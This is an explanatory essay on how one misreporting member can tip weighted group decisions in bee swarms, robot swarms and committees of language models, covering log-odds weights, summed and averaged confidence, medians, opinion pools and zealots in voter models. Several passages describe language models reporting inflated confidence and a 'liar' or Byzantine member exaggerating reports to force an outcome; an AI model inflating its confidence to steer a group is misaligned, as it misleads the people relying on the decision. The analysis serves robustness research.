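# When one misreporting member can tip a quality-weighted group decision

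## How groups weight votes by reported quality

A quality-weighted decision is a group choice in which a member's influence grows with the option quality, or the confidence, that the member reports. Honeybee swarms choose their nests this way, and engineers have built robot swarms and committees of AI language models that do the same. Suppose a company asks seven advisers which of two suppliers, X or Y, is more reliable, and how sure they are as a percentage. Four name X, at 55, 55, 60 and 60 per cent. Three name Y, at 65, 70 and 99 per cent. X would win a simple vote by four to three, but the company adds up the percentages, so Y wins by 234 to 230. X was the more reliable supplier, and the adviser who reported 99 per cent had evidence that justified only about 60.

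The company had a decent reason not to count every vote equally. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of jurors is more likely to be right than any single juror, provided that they judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right (List, Elsholtz and Seeley, 2009, *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*). Real advisers are rarely equally accurate, and counting their votes equally ignores information about who is more accurate. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point about groups of language models in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. A group that knew each member's track record could use it to set the weights. Often the group has no such record, so it bases each member's weight on a number that the member supplies.

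### The best-of-n problem

Robotics researchers use the term "best-of-n problem" for the general task in which a group must agree on the best of n options when each member has only local, noisy information. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?*, counts the problem as solved once a large majority of the swarm shares one opinion, and reserves the word "consensus" for when every member does. The size of the majority matters because a swarm that sets off for a new location while its members still favour different ones may lose some of them.

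Biologists use almost the same term. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) say a honeybee swarm follows a "best-of-N" rule, sampling some number of possible homes and trying to pick the best. The bees do not know in advance how many sites exist, how good they are or in what order they will turn up. But the sites stay where they are, so a swarm can consider several at once and add another without giving up much.

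Valentini describes each option by a quality and a cost. For a bee swarm, a cavity's volume, sun exposure and height above the ground all contribute to its quality, while its distance is a cost because scouts may never find a site that is too far away. If the best site is also the hardest to find, few members will have seen it. Giving more influence to members who report higher quality is one way for the group to let those few prevail over the many who have seen worse sites.

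### Bees, robots and language models

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with a large part of the workers, and the swarm settles in a cluster, typically on a branch, while a few hundred scouts look for a home. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen from side to side, circles back to the start, and repeats the run. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and the length of the run indicates its distance.

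A scout dances more of these circuits for a better site. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, *American Scientist*, 2006) reports that a scout tends to make a hundred circuits or more after her first trip to a first-rite site, but only a dozen or so after her first trip to a mediocre one. The dance for the better site is also livelier, which Seeley and Buhrman traced to a quicker return between waggle runs. A longer dance draws more followers, who inspect the cavity for themselves and dance for it only if they too find it worth having. A scout who keeps visiting her site dances less after each trip and eventually stops. The swarm starts preparing to leave when enough scouts have gathered at one site, a threshold that biologists call a quorum, even if some bees are still dancing for another.

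Robots can do much the same with radio or infrared messages. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) studies a design in which each robot supports one option at a time and alternates between two phases. It first explores, taking rough measurements of its option's quality, and then broadcasts its choice to nearby robots for a time proportional to its estimate. The physical experiments used 50 small robots on a floor of red and blue tiles, with the two colours as the options. The robots send a colour in each message and convey its quality by how long they broadcast, since longer broadcasts reach more neighbours.

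A language model can give an answer along with a number for how likely that answer is to be right, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Lin and colleagues note that this works even when outsiders can see only the model's text, and that it adds little to the running cost. Another method is to put the same question to the model several times and use the share of the most common answer as its confidence. In a committee of models, software can then weight each answer by its confidence. Overstating confidence takes a language model no extra effort, whereas a scout has to keep dancing to make a strong report and a robot has to spend time broadcasting.

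### Quality and confidence

In these examples, bees and robots report the quality of an option, while advisers and language models report their own chance of being right. The two can differ widely for the same member at the same moment. For example, a scout bee may be certain after a thorough inspection that a cavity is mediocre, in which case its honest dance would be short.

Many decision rules treat reported quality and reported confidence the same way, because they use the number only as a weight behind the option that the member names. The company's tally would have been the same if the seven figures had been ratings of the suppliers. Under such rules, inflation, meaning a report of higher quality or confidence than the evidence supports, adds the same extra influence in either case, so an analysis of long dances also applies to high percentages. In some tasks the two quantities are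 themselves closely related. In one version of Zakir and colleagues' experiment, the robots had to find the predominant colour, and the quality of red was the share of red tiles, so measuring a lot of red was also evidence that red was the right answer.

A second scout can check a reported quality by visiting the cavity, but checking an adviser's confidence takes a record of many answers, because an adviser is calibrated if the answers given at, say, 80 per cent confidence turn out right 80 per cent of the time. The scales differ too, because a probability stops at 100 per cent, while a quality score has no upper limit unless someone sets one. If a group averages its members' ratings of an option, a rating is one of the values in the average, while a confidence can only be the weight on such a value. An adviser who inflates the rating therefore raises the group's estimate, while one who inflates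 the confidence pulls the estimate towards their own rating, which may be low.

### Three families of rule

Rules for turning such reports into a choice fall into three broad families. The simplest, which the company used, is the single weighted vote. Every member reports once, someone adds up the weights behind each option, and the option with the largest total wins. Committees of language models can also work this way. In ReConcile, a protocol described by Lin and colleagues, models discuss a question and state their confidence in their answers. A program then adjusts those figures, because different models use the scale differently, and picks the answer with the most confidence behind it. A single vote needs a central counter whom every member can reach, and the count itself gives the other members no chance to react to a strange report.

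A group can decide by repeated copying, with no one tallying the votes. Each member supports one option at a time and occasionally switches to the option of another member it happens to meet. Supporters of a better option advertise it for longer, so a chance encounter is more likely to be with one of them. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo presented a rule of this kind, the weighted voter model, in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*. In a variant, the majority rule, a robot adopts whatever option most of its neighbours favour. Bee swarms work somewhat similarly, but a recruited scout looks at the site before she advertises it. In all forms of copying, influence passes down a chain, because a member who wins over a neighbour gains a new advertiser, who may then win over others.

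In repeated averaging, each member holds a numerical estimate, rather than a preferred option as in copying, and moves it part of the way towards the others' estimates in each round. O'Bryan, Beier and Salas (2020), in *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence*, give the example of a school of fish heading for a target. Each fish swims towards its own imprecise estimate of the target's location while trying to stay with its neighbours, and the school ends up moving in the mean direction. A committee can average its ratings of each option in the same way and choose the option with the highest rating once the ratings have settled. Reported confidence acts as a weight if members move further towards colleagues who sound sure. Unlike copying, averaging can leave everyone with a value that nobody held at the start.

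### Four members who look alike

A member misreports when their report differs, through error or deceit, from the option's true quality or from their own true chance of being right. When a report of 99 per cent or an unusually long dance is wrong, at least four kinds of member could have produced it.

A noisy member's reports scatter around the truth, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no tendency in either direction. Scout bees are noisy in this sense. In one trial for *Sensory coding of nest site value in honeybee swarms*, on 17 July 2007, a scout marked with red paint spent about ten minutes at a roomy nest box and returned to dance 162 waggle runs for it. A scout marked with blue spent 25 minutes at the same box and did not dance. Some of that difference may not be noise, because the red bee had discovered the box and discoverers were more likely to dance than later visitors.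 In their model of a swarm, List and colleagues represent the scatter by making each bee as likely to overrate a site by a given factor as to underrate it by the same factor.

An overconfident member consistently reports too much confidence. The adviser who gave 99 per cent on evidence worth 60 may have felt that certain, and will probably feel just as certain next time. Lin and colleagues describe a similar habit in language models, which tend to give high, round figures. List and colleagues' model also allows for another kind of misreporting, in which a bee dances for a site she has not inspected, so the length of her dance does not depend on the site's quality. In their simulations, such a bee dances for about as long as the best site would warrant, though she does not intend to deceive.

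Stubbornness is a different kind of fault, because a stubborn member's original report may have been accurate. The modelling literature calls such a member a zealot. It keeps advertising one option, which may happen to be the best one, and never changes its mind. Zakir and colleagues' stubborn robots broadcast like the others but ignore every message they receive. A zealot is indistinguishable from an ordinary supporter in a single vote, because the two differ only when members have a chance to revise their opinions.

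The liar knowingly gives a false report to get a particular outcome. A liar can choose when to misreport and by how much, report accurately for months beforehand, and pass for any of the other three. Computer scientists often avoid guessing at motives and speak of a Byzantine agent, a member that may behave in any way, through fault or malice, without the others knowing which member it is. Even an honest sender may appear to lie. The disturbances that Zakir and colleagues model include an attacker who intercepts and alters messages, and the receiving robot cannot tell an altered message from a false one.

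A single report is not enough to tell whether a member is noisy, overconfident, a zealot or a liar. A series of reports may be enough. Scattered reports suggest noise, reports that consistently lean one way suggest overconfidence, and reports that never change in response to anything suggest a zealot, but a careful liar can fake any of these patterns.

### When a member tips the decision

A misreporting member tips a decision when the group would have chosen differently had that member reported honestly. Many false reports don't change the choice. An honest report here is one that matches the option's true quality or the member's true chance of being right, whatever the member's motive, so a sincere but overconfident adviser can also tip a decision. The comparison assumes that everyone else keeps the same evidence and habits and, if the rule has several rounds, responds to the honest report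 as they would to any other.

In the company's case, an honest report of 60 per cent would have left Y with 195 points against 230, and X would have won, so the adviser tipped the decision. If the evidence had really been worth 96 per cent, Y would have won by 231 to 230 anyway, and the three extra points would have inflated the report without changing the outcome. If the adviser was lying and privately thought X was the better supplier, an honest report would have named X, and both totals would have changed. For a zealot, the natural comparison is with a member that starts out supporting the same option but revises its opinion by the same rule as everyone else.

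Under this definition, an honest adviser whose vote settles a close contest has not tipped the decision, even though the outcome would have been different without that vote. Whether a member tipped the decision also doesn't depend on whether the group chose correctly. Honest members can choose badly on poor evidence, and an exaggerated report can push a group towards the better option by luck.

When members copy one another repeatedly, chance decides who meets whom, so the same swarm may choose different options on different days. A single run therefore cannot show whether a false report tipped the outcome. An experimenter has to do many runs with the false report and many with the honest one, then compare how often the group picks each option. If the worse option wins three runs in ten instead of one in ten, the misreporting member has tipped some of those runs, but the experimenter cannot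 tell which ones.

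## How far one inflated report can move a single vote

Adding up the weights that everyone else puts behind each option shows whether one member can change the result of a weighted vote. In the company's case, the other six advisers gave X 230 points and Y 135, so X led by 95. The seventh adviser's 99 points for Y overturned that lead.

More generally, suppose one member names option B with weight w, while the others favour option A over B by a margin M. B wins if w is greater than M, but the member has tipped the decision only if B would have lost under an honest report. If the member honestly favours B with a smaller weight h, the exaggeration tips the vote when M lies between h and w. In the adviser's case, h was 60, M was 95 and w was 99. If the member honestly favours A but names B, any w above M tips the vote, because an honest report would have added to A's lead. With more than two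 options, w has to exceed B's deficit against the option that leads among the other members.

The company used the reported percentage itself as the weight. Other rules turn the same report into a much larger or smaller weight.

### Log-odds weights

Suppose for now that the group knows each member's chance p of being right. Suppose also that the members share a goal but differ in ability, that they judge independently, and that the two options are equally likely to be right at the outset. Then no rule gives the group a higher chance of choosing correctly than a weighted majority in which each vote has weight ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds that the member is right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*,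 both give this theorem.

The logarithm is used because independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* with three students judging a suspect. One votes for innocence with 76 per cent confidence, or odds of about 3.2 to 1. The other two vote for guilt with 51 per cent confidence, or odds of 1.04 to 1 each. Dividing 3.2 by 1.04 twice leaves odds of roughly 3 to 1 for innocence, so the group should be about 75 per cent sure of innocence, although two of its three members voted guilty. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, 1.15 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 1.07, and a positive sum means the verdict is innocent.

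A member with p = 0.5 gets a weight of zero because their vote is no better than a coin flip. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, and the group counts the vote as evidence against the option the member chose. If one option is more likely before anyone votes, its prior log-odds also go into the sum, and an inflated report for the other option must outweigh them. A prior probability of 0.9 for A protects A as much as five extra votes from members who are right 60 per cent of the time.

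A vote's weight rises steeply as the member's reported probability of being correct approaches 1. A report of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.41, a report of 0.95 gives 2.94, and a report of 0.999 gives 6.9, enough to outvote 17 opposing members at 0.6. Raising a report from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about as much weight as one more member at 0.6, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds nearly as much as six. At exactly 1 the weight is infinite, and Meyen and colleagues adopt the convention that the group then becomes certain too. If two of three members are certain of opposite answers, the convention discards both votes and lets the third member decide.

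All of this holds as long as p is the member's actual accuracy. Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating p from a track record or, failing that, from the assessments of other experts. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, add that a member's rate of agreement with the majority can be used when the correct answers are unknown. None of these methods relies on the member's own report. If a group uses self-reported confidence as p, the weights are optimal when everyone is calibrated, but any member can report a number as high as they like.

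High claims of accuracy are also the hardest to check. A member who is right 99 per cent of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly, so a perfect record of that length does little to separate 0.99 from 0.999, though the weight for 0.999 is about 1.5 times the weight for 0.99. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses the case where a group has to estimate p from such records. Its guarantee that the estimated weight is close to the true one requires enough answers for the member to have made a fair number of mistakes, which at 0.999 means many thousands of answers. A short record may contain no mistakes, and the formula then gives infinite weight to someone who may simply have been lucky.

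### The expert who might be a liar

Suppose one member of a five-person committee is right 95 per cent of the time and the other four are each right 60 per cent of the time. The expert's log-odds weight of 2.94 exceeds the other four's combined 1.62, so under the optimal rule the committee always follows the expert and is right 95 per cent of the time. Under a plain majority, the expert's vote decides the outcome only when the other four split two against two, which happens on about 35 per cent of questions. Majority voting makes the committee right about 80 per cent of the time, 15 percentage points less than weighted voting.

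If the fifth member still reports 0.95 but is in fact flipping a coin, the weighted committee is right half the time and the plain majority is right 65 per cent of the time. If the fifth member always names the wrong option, the weighted committee is never right, and the plain majority is right 48 per cent of the time. Weighting has made the committee exactly as accurate as its fifth member. Under a plain majority, that member can change the result only when the other four are tied, which limits both the good and the harm they can do.

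The comparison also shows how much overconfidence the weighted rule can tolerate. If the fifth member is right with probability q, the weighted committee is right with probability q, and the majority with probability 0.475 + 0.346q. The two are equal when q is about 0.73. So a member who claims an accuracy of 0.95 but has one of 0.75 is still worth following if the only alternative is a plain majority. A determined liar could replace a true expert on up to about 23 per cent of questions before a plain majority would do better on average. That average may not be reassuring if the liar can choose which questions to lie about.

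Modest inflation by a competent member can change a good many decisions with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the fifth member's true accuracy is 0.8, which gives an honest weight of 1.39. That is enough to overrule a three-to-one split among the others, but not all four. By claiming 0.95, the member can overrule all four as well, which changes just under 5 per cent of decisions. In more than two-fifths of those cases the other four are wrong and the exaggeration corrects their mistake, so overall accuracy falls only from 80.5 to 80 per cent. Serious losses occur when a member's accuracy is far below what their weight implies.

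Some evidence suggests that people weight votes more equally than is optimal without being told to. Meyen and colleagues had 21 students, in seven groups of three, judge whether a fair or a biased coin had produced rapid sequences of red and blue discs. Each student saw a different sequence and gave an answer and a confidence rating before the group discussed the problem. The groups were about as accurate as a log-odds vote on their individual answers, and more accurate than a plain majority vote. But they weighted the votes somewhat more equally than the log-odds formula does, and were less confident in the result than the formula implies. People tend to be well calibrated in this task, and no one had a reason to lie, so the study is better evidence of the benefits of weighting than of its risks.

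### When the others are not independent

The calculations for the committee assumed that the four weaker members make mistakes independently. If they all rely on one source, or are four copies of the same language model, they may always vote alike. Lin and colleagues point out that perfectly correlated votes provide only as much evidence as a single vote. In the committee of five, the four would then outvote the fifth member every time under plain majority rule, and the committee would be right 60 per cent of the time whether that member was an expert or a liar. Correlation can therefore protect a group from one bad member, but it also limits the group's accuracy to that of the shared source.

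Votes are no longer independent when a group knows that one member is lying but not which one. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, while the other two are each right with probability r. A unanimous vote must then be mistaken, since it includes the voter who is always wrong. If r is 0.9, a simple majority chooses correctly 81 per cent of the time, and a rule that follows two-to-one majorities but reverses unanimous votes reaches 82 per cent. No system of positive weights can reproduce that rule, because it requires an extra vote for an option to count against it. The gain is small and depends on being sure that there is exactly one such voter, but the example shows that log-odds weights stop being optimal once the group knows something about how its members' errors are related.

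### Adding up confidence

The company and the ReConcile protocol both add up the confidence behind each option. ReConcile first adjusts each reported figure, and the adjustment function determines how much weight a high report gains. Without adjustment, no report can weigh more than 1, so a liar who claims certainty has the same weight as 1.67 members who report 0.6. Under log-odds weights, the same liar would outweigh any number of those members.

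In the committee of five, this restraint makes summed confidence give the same decisions as a plain majority. A three-to-one split among the weaker members produces a margin of 1.2, which neither the expert's 0.95 nor a liar's 1 can overturn. Accuracy is again 80, 65 or 48 per cent, depending on who the fifth member is. The rule therefore loses all the accuracy that optimal weights would gain from a real expert.

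When confidence scores are summed, a member who flips a coin and honestly reports 0.5 still adds half a point to whichever option the coin selects. With two options, reasonable weights therefore range only from 0.5 to 1, so the largest is at most twice the smallest. With ten options, an honest member may have only 20 per cent confidence in their best guess, and a member who falsely claims certainty then counts as much as five such members.

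Subtracting one half from each report removes the coin-flipper's influence and gives a rule between these extremes. Berend and Kontorovich use this weight when they have only a few past answers from each member, partly because it cannot become infinite. They note one drawback, which is that the rule cannot exploit a single highly competent expert as the log-odds rule can. The table shows how many opposing members at 0.6 each report would balance.

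| Reported chance of being right | Log-odds | Confidence minus one half | Confidence itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 0.95 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 1.65 |
| 0.999 | 17.0 | 4.99 | 1.67 |
| 1 | no limit | 5 | 1.67 |

Confidence can also decide who votes without affecting how much a vote counts. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proposes a model in which each agent tracks its own successes on earlier tasks and votes only if it is sufficiently sure that it does better than chance. Every vote counts as one, so an agent that inflates its confidence gains at most one vote. But if all four weaker members of the committee honestly doubted themselves enough to abstain, a single liar would decide the outcome with that vote.

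### Averaging confidence

Averaging confidence instead of summing it removes the protection that additional honest members provide. CP-WBFT, a protocol for committees of language models, averages the confidence of each option's supporters and chooses the option with the highest average. Under this rule, one member who falsely reports 1.0 for B beats six members who report 0.95 for A. That member would also beat sixty, because adding members who report 0.95 doesn't change A's average.

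If everyone else honestly reports 0.6, a lone false report of 0.61 is enough to decide the vote. The committee of five always sides with its most confident member, so its accuracy is 95, 50 or zero per cent, as it was with log-odds weights. But no number of members at 0.6 can overrule the expert under this rule, whereas eight can under the log-odds rule if they all disagree with the expert.

When options are ranked by average confidence, a member can also make an option lose by voting for it with low reported confidence. Suppose six members name A at 0.95 and one names B at 0.9, so A leads. If an eighth member votes for A and reports 0.5, A's average drops to about 0.89 and B wins. If that member was in fact confident in A, they tipped the decision by understating their confidence. When confidence is summed instead, a vote for A with any positive confidence can only help A.

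### Scores and the median

Suppose instead that five judges score two options from 0 to 10. Four of them give A 6 and B 4. The fifth would honestly give the same scores but wants B to win, so gives A 0 and B 10. The mean score is 4.8 for A and 5.2 for B, so B wins even though four of the five judges prefer A.

The same tipping condition applies to the totals. Each of the four honest judges puts A ahead by 2 points, for a total margin of 8, but a single misreporting judge can give B an advantage of up to 10. Five honest judges would have produced a tie, and six would have kept A ahead. A wider scale also makes tipping easier when honest judges use only the middle of it. If the same four judges still gave A 6 and B 4 on a scale from 0 to 100, the misreporting judge could give B an advantage of 100 points. With no upper limit, one judge could outweigh any number of others.

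The median, the middle of the judges' scores in order, is 6 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. The fifth judge's 0 has the same effect as a 5 would, because both fall below the middle score. One judge can still tip a median when the honest scores are spread out. Suppose the other four judges give A scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8 and all give B 6. If the fifth judge honestly gives A 7 and B 6, A's median is 7 and A wins. If the fifth judge gives A a 0 instead, A's median falls to 5 and B wins. However extreme the lie, the median stays between the other four judges' two middle scores, which are 5 and 7 for A.

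### Opinion pools and the veto

A group may want to derive a probability from its members' reports, for example to decide how much to spend on a precaution. Statisticians call the rule for combining the members' probabilities an opinion pool. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) imagine three epidemiologists, Anya, Bon and Carys, who put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20, 60 and 70 per cent. A linear pool with equal weights takes the ordinary average, 50 per cent. This average always lies between the lowest and highest reports, and one member of three can move it by at most about 33 percentage points.

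A logarithmic (or geometric) pool multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, takes the cube root (or the nth root for n members), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the epidemiologists this gives about 49 per cent, close to the average. The two pools differ much more when someone makes an extreme report. If Anya reports 1 per cent instead of 20, the linear pool falls to 44 per cent and the logarithmic pool to 25. If she reports zero, the linear pool is still 43 per cent. The logarithmic pool falls to zero whatever Bon and Carys report, because it multiplies their probabilities by hers.

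This veto is equivalent to the infinite log-odds weight. With two outcomes, the logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds, while a log-odds vote adds them up, so the two always favour the same outcome. If two members veto different outcomes, every outcome may get zero probability, and the pool then gives no result. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid this by admitting only members who give every possibility a positive probability.

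Forbidding reports of zero keeps the logarithmic pool well defined but does little to restrain a liar. Suppose four members give A a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.0001. The logarithmic pool puts A at about 48 per cent, so the group chooses B, while the linear pool still puts A at 72 per cent. The liar's influence on the logarithmic pool depends on the smallest probability a member can report. If the group treated anything below 0.01 as 0.01, the fifth member could offset two of the others, but not three.

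Multiplying probabilities still makes sense when experts have separate private evidence. If several such experts each arrive at 0.9, Dietrich and List argue, the group should be more than 90 per cent sure, because its members together know more than any one of them. A linear pool can never go above 0.9 in that case. Multiplying the probabilities without taking a root gives the stronger conclusion, provided that the members started from even odds. A group that switches to a linear pool for fear of a veto therefore loses part of the value of having independent members. When the experts are interpreting the same evidence, this reason to go above 0.9 no longer applies, and Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool, which leaves a unanimous figure unchanged but keeps the veto.

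### The largest weight and the honest margin

Under any rule that adds up weights, a single report can overturn the decision when the largest weight it can obtain is greater than the honest margin, with both measured in multiples of a typical honest member's weight. Measured this way, the largest weight depends mostly on the rule, while the margin depends on how much the members know and how much they agree.

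More members usually mean a larger margin, but it grows slowly when each knows little. With 20 others who are each right 60 per cent of the time, a single ordinary vote matters only if they split evenly, which happens on about 12 per cent of questions, compared with 35 per cent when there were four. Under log-odds weights, a member who falsely reported 0.999 and voted wrongly would still win unless at least 19 of the 20 were right, which happens about once in 1,900 questions. Each additional member adds only a fifth of a vote to the expected margin (0.6 minus 0.4), so about 86 would be needed for that margin to match the false report. Even then, the misreporting member would win roughly half the time.

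The typical weight in the ratio can also shrink. A report of 0.999 outvotes 17 members who report 0.6, but 172 who report 0.51. The same rule is therefore much more vulnerable on hard questions, where honest members have little confidence to report. The damage from overturning a narrow margin depends on why the margin is narrow. If advisers are split between two suppliers because the two are almost equally reliable, a liar who tips the choice does little damage. If they are split because one supplier is much worse and hardly anyone has found out, the margin is just as easy to overturn, but choosing the worse supplier does far more damage.

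## One stubborn member in a group that copies its neighbours

A misreporting member has one chance to overturn the honest margin in a single vote, but in a group that decides by repeated copying, a stubborn member can win a neighbour over again if it changes back. Whether this is enough to tip the decision depends on how quickly the other members spread the better option in the meantime.

### The weighted voter model step by step

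In the weighted voter model, members alternate between exploring the option they support and advertising it for a time proportional to its estimated quality. In Valentini's description, a member listens to its neighbours while it advertises, then picks one of them at random and adopts that neighbour's option. It explores again even if its option has not changed, because repeated measurements reduce the effect of noise.

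No member compares the two options directly. Suppose A has quality 1, B has quality 0.8, and a large group splits evenly between them. Supporters of A advertise for longer, so about 56 per cent of the messages are for A, and after one round of copying about 56 per cent of the members support A. Support for A rises to 61 per cent after the second round and about 90 per cent after the tenth.

The rule works because members give up their opinions easily, which a zealot can exploit. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) notes that each voter in the plain voter model, where every opinion gets equal airtime, can be thought of as having no self-confidence. The weighted version changes how often members hear each option, but a single contrary message is still enough to convert the listener.

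### An equation for a group with zealots

Zakir and colleagues call this way of copying "direct switch" and describe it with one equation:

da/dt = ab(1 − η)(q_a − q_b) + η(bη_a − aη_b)

Here a and b are best read as the shares of supporters of A and B among the members who can change their minds, because the zealots enter the equation separately. So b = 1 − a, and da/dt is the rate at which A's share changes. The options have qualities q_a and q_b, and A is the better one.

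The asocial share, η, is the fraction of opinion updates in which a member responds to a zealot, a corrupted message or its own private discovery instead of a representative peer. Of these asocial updates, a fraction η_a favours A and η_b favours B, with η_a + η_b = 1. If a group of N members contains z zealots, then η = z/N, the chance that a randomly chosen contact is a zealot, and η_b is the fraction of zealots who back B.

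The first term describes ordinary copying. Supporters of different options meet at a rate proportional to ab. A's supporters convert B's at a rate proportional to q_a, and B's convert A's at a rate proportional to q_b, so A's net gain depends on q_a − q_b. The second term describes asocial updates, which move supporters in both directions between A and B. Without zealots or other asocial influences, η is zero, and A's share grows until everyone supports it.

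### A zealot for the worse option

If every zealot backs B, then η_a = 0 and η_b = 1, and the equation becomes:

da/dt = a[b(1 − η)(q_a − q_b) − η]

A's share stops changing when a is zero or when the bracket is zero. The bracket is zero when B's share is:

b* = η/((1 − η)(q_a − q_b))

A gains members when B's share is above b* and loses them when it is below, so B's share settles at b* from any start in which A has some support. B's share cannot exceed 1, so if the formula gives 1 or more, A loses members at every split and B, the worse option, takes over the whole group.

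In a group of ten with one zealot and q_a = 1, the formula gives 1.39 when q_b is 0.92, so the whole group settles on B. When q_b is 0.8, B's share settles at 0.56, a narrow majority for the worse option, and when q_b is 0.5, it settles at only 0.22. In a group of 100 with one zealot and q_b at 0.92, B's share is 0.13.

For one zealot, the formula simplifies to 1/((N − 1)(q_a − q_b)), which gives the largest group the zealot can take over. That is 13 members when the qualities differ by 0.08, six when they differ by 0.2, and three when they differ by 0.5. The zealot can keep at least half of the others on the worse option in groups about twice as large, up to 26, 11 and five members respectively.

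The outcome here depends on the difference between the qualities as well as their ratio. If A and B have qualities of 0.5 and 0.4, B is still 80 per cent as good as A, but one zealot in ten now wins over the whole group instead of 56 per cent of it. Honest supporters of mediocre options don't advertise for long, while the zealot in the equation advertises as persistently as before. Confidence-weighted votes have a similar weakness on hard questions, where honest members have little confidence to report.

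The equation assumes an infinitely large group, so it is only a rough guide when N is 10. Chance has a large effect in a group that small, even without a zealot. Suppose ten ordinary members start with five on each side, and each switch is towards A with probability q_a/(q_a + q_b). If q_a is 1, a standard random-walk calculation gives A a 60 per cent chance of eventually winning when q_b is 0.92, 75 per cent when it is 0.8, and 97 per cent when it is 0.5. In the first case the group would often choose the worse option without a zealot, so a zealot would not be the cause of every wrong decision in a group that had one. With the same two options, a group of 100 that starts evenly split chooses the better one more than 98 per cent of the time.

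### Advertising for longer

A zealot can also inflate its report. If it advertises k times as long as the equation assumes, other members should hear it about k times as often, which raises η from z/N to kz/(N − z + kz) and multiplies b* by k. This is an inference from the model, not a result from Zakir and colleagues.

In a group of 100 choosing between qualities of 1 and 0.92, a lone zealot would need to advertise about eight times as long to take over, and about four times as long to hold half of the others. Advertising eight times as long has the same effect on the other 99 members as eight separate zealots would. If the lower quality were 0.5, the zealot would need to advertise about 50 times as long to take over.

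The original equation already includes some exaggeration. Its asocial term is not weighted by quality, so a zealot advertises B for as long as an honest supporter would advertise an option with quality 1. If the zealot refused to change its mind but advertised B only for as long as its quality warranted, k would equal q_b. In the group of ten with q_b at 0.8, B's share would then settle at 0.44 instead of 0.56. In this case, the better option loses its majority only because the zealot also exaggerates B's quality.

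The maximum k depends on the design. Zakir and colleagues' robots explore for 3,000 control cycles on average and broadcast for 1,300 when an option has quality 1. An honest robot therefore broadcasts at most about 30 per cent of the time, and one that never paused would have a k of about 3.3. When the qualities differ by 0.08, the basic equation implies that this would raise the largest group a lone zealot could take over from 13 to 42. If members could instead declare a number and receive airtime in proportion, k would have no limit unless the designer set one.

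### One zealot between equal options

Much of the theory of zealots leaves out quality by treating the two options as equally good and all members as equally persuasive. The only asymmetry is that one member, the zealot, never changes its mind. In a finite group that follows the plain voter model, a single zealot is enough to bring everyone to its opinion, as Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues explain in *Breaking co-existence* (2025). Without a zealot, copying can end in agreement on either option, because once everyone agrees there is no other opinion left to copy. With a zealot for B, the others may all support A for a while, but eventually one of them copies the zealot. Agreement on B is the only state the group cannot leave, so the group eventually reaches it.

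An infinite group may behave differently. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, placed voters on a regular grid, where each copies only its nearest neighbours, and put one zealot at the centre. The zealot could adopt a neighbour's opinion, but it could also return to its favoured opinion without copying anyone. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), "zealot" originally meant a biased voter of this sort in the voter model, not necessarily a fully committed one.

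On a line of voters, Mobilia's zealot eventually wins everyone over, and the gap between a voter's average opinion and the zealot's halves each time the elapsed time quadruples. On a flat grid, the zealot also wins, but extremely slowly, because the gap after time t is proportional to 1/ln t and halves only when the elapsed time is squared. The gap at 100 units of time halves by 10,000 units and halves again by 100 million.

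In three dimensions the zealot's influence fades with distance and never reaches everyone. In one of Mobilia's examples, a voter about three steps from the zealot starts with a 50 per cent chance of sharing its opinion and ends up with a 51.7 per cent chance.

The number of dimensions matters because tracing a voter's opinion back to the neighbour it came from, then to that neighbour's source, and so on, produces a random walk over the grid. On a line or a plane, this walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so.

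### How long the takeover takes

A zealot's eventual takeover matters little if the group decides long before it happens. When the options are equally good and members mix freely, a zealot who starts alone will, on average, have half of the other members on its side after each has updated about seven times in a group of ten, or about 69 times in a group of 100. A committee that stops after five rounds may therefore avoid being won over, even though in theory the zealot always wins eventually.

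A zealot's option can take far longer to win over the group when it is worse than its rival. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, analysed groups in which members copy others with a probability proportional to their success, which works like airtime here. In their model, M zealots always support one option, while N ordinary members (not counting the zealots) can switch. The zealots' option always takes over eventually, even if it is worse. If it is r times as good as its rival, the takeover is fast when r exceeds 1/(1 + M/N). Below that value, the average takeover time grows exponentially with group size.

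This threshold matches Zakir and colleagues' equation for a zealot that advertises its option only as long as the option deserves. Nakajima and Masuda also give an exact formula for the average time until everyone supports the zealot's option. The table applies this formula to one zealot whose colleagues all start out supporting the other option, and shows the average number of times each colleague updates.

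| Quality of the zealot's option (rival = 1) | Group of 10 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 160 |
| 0.92 | 19 | 8,000 |
| 0.8 | 29 | 1 billion |
| 0.5 | 300 | more than 10²⁸ |

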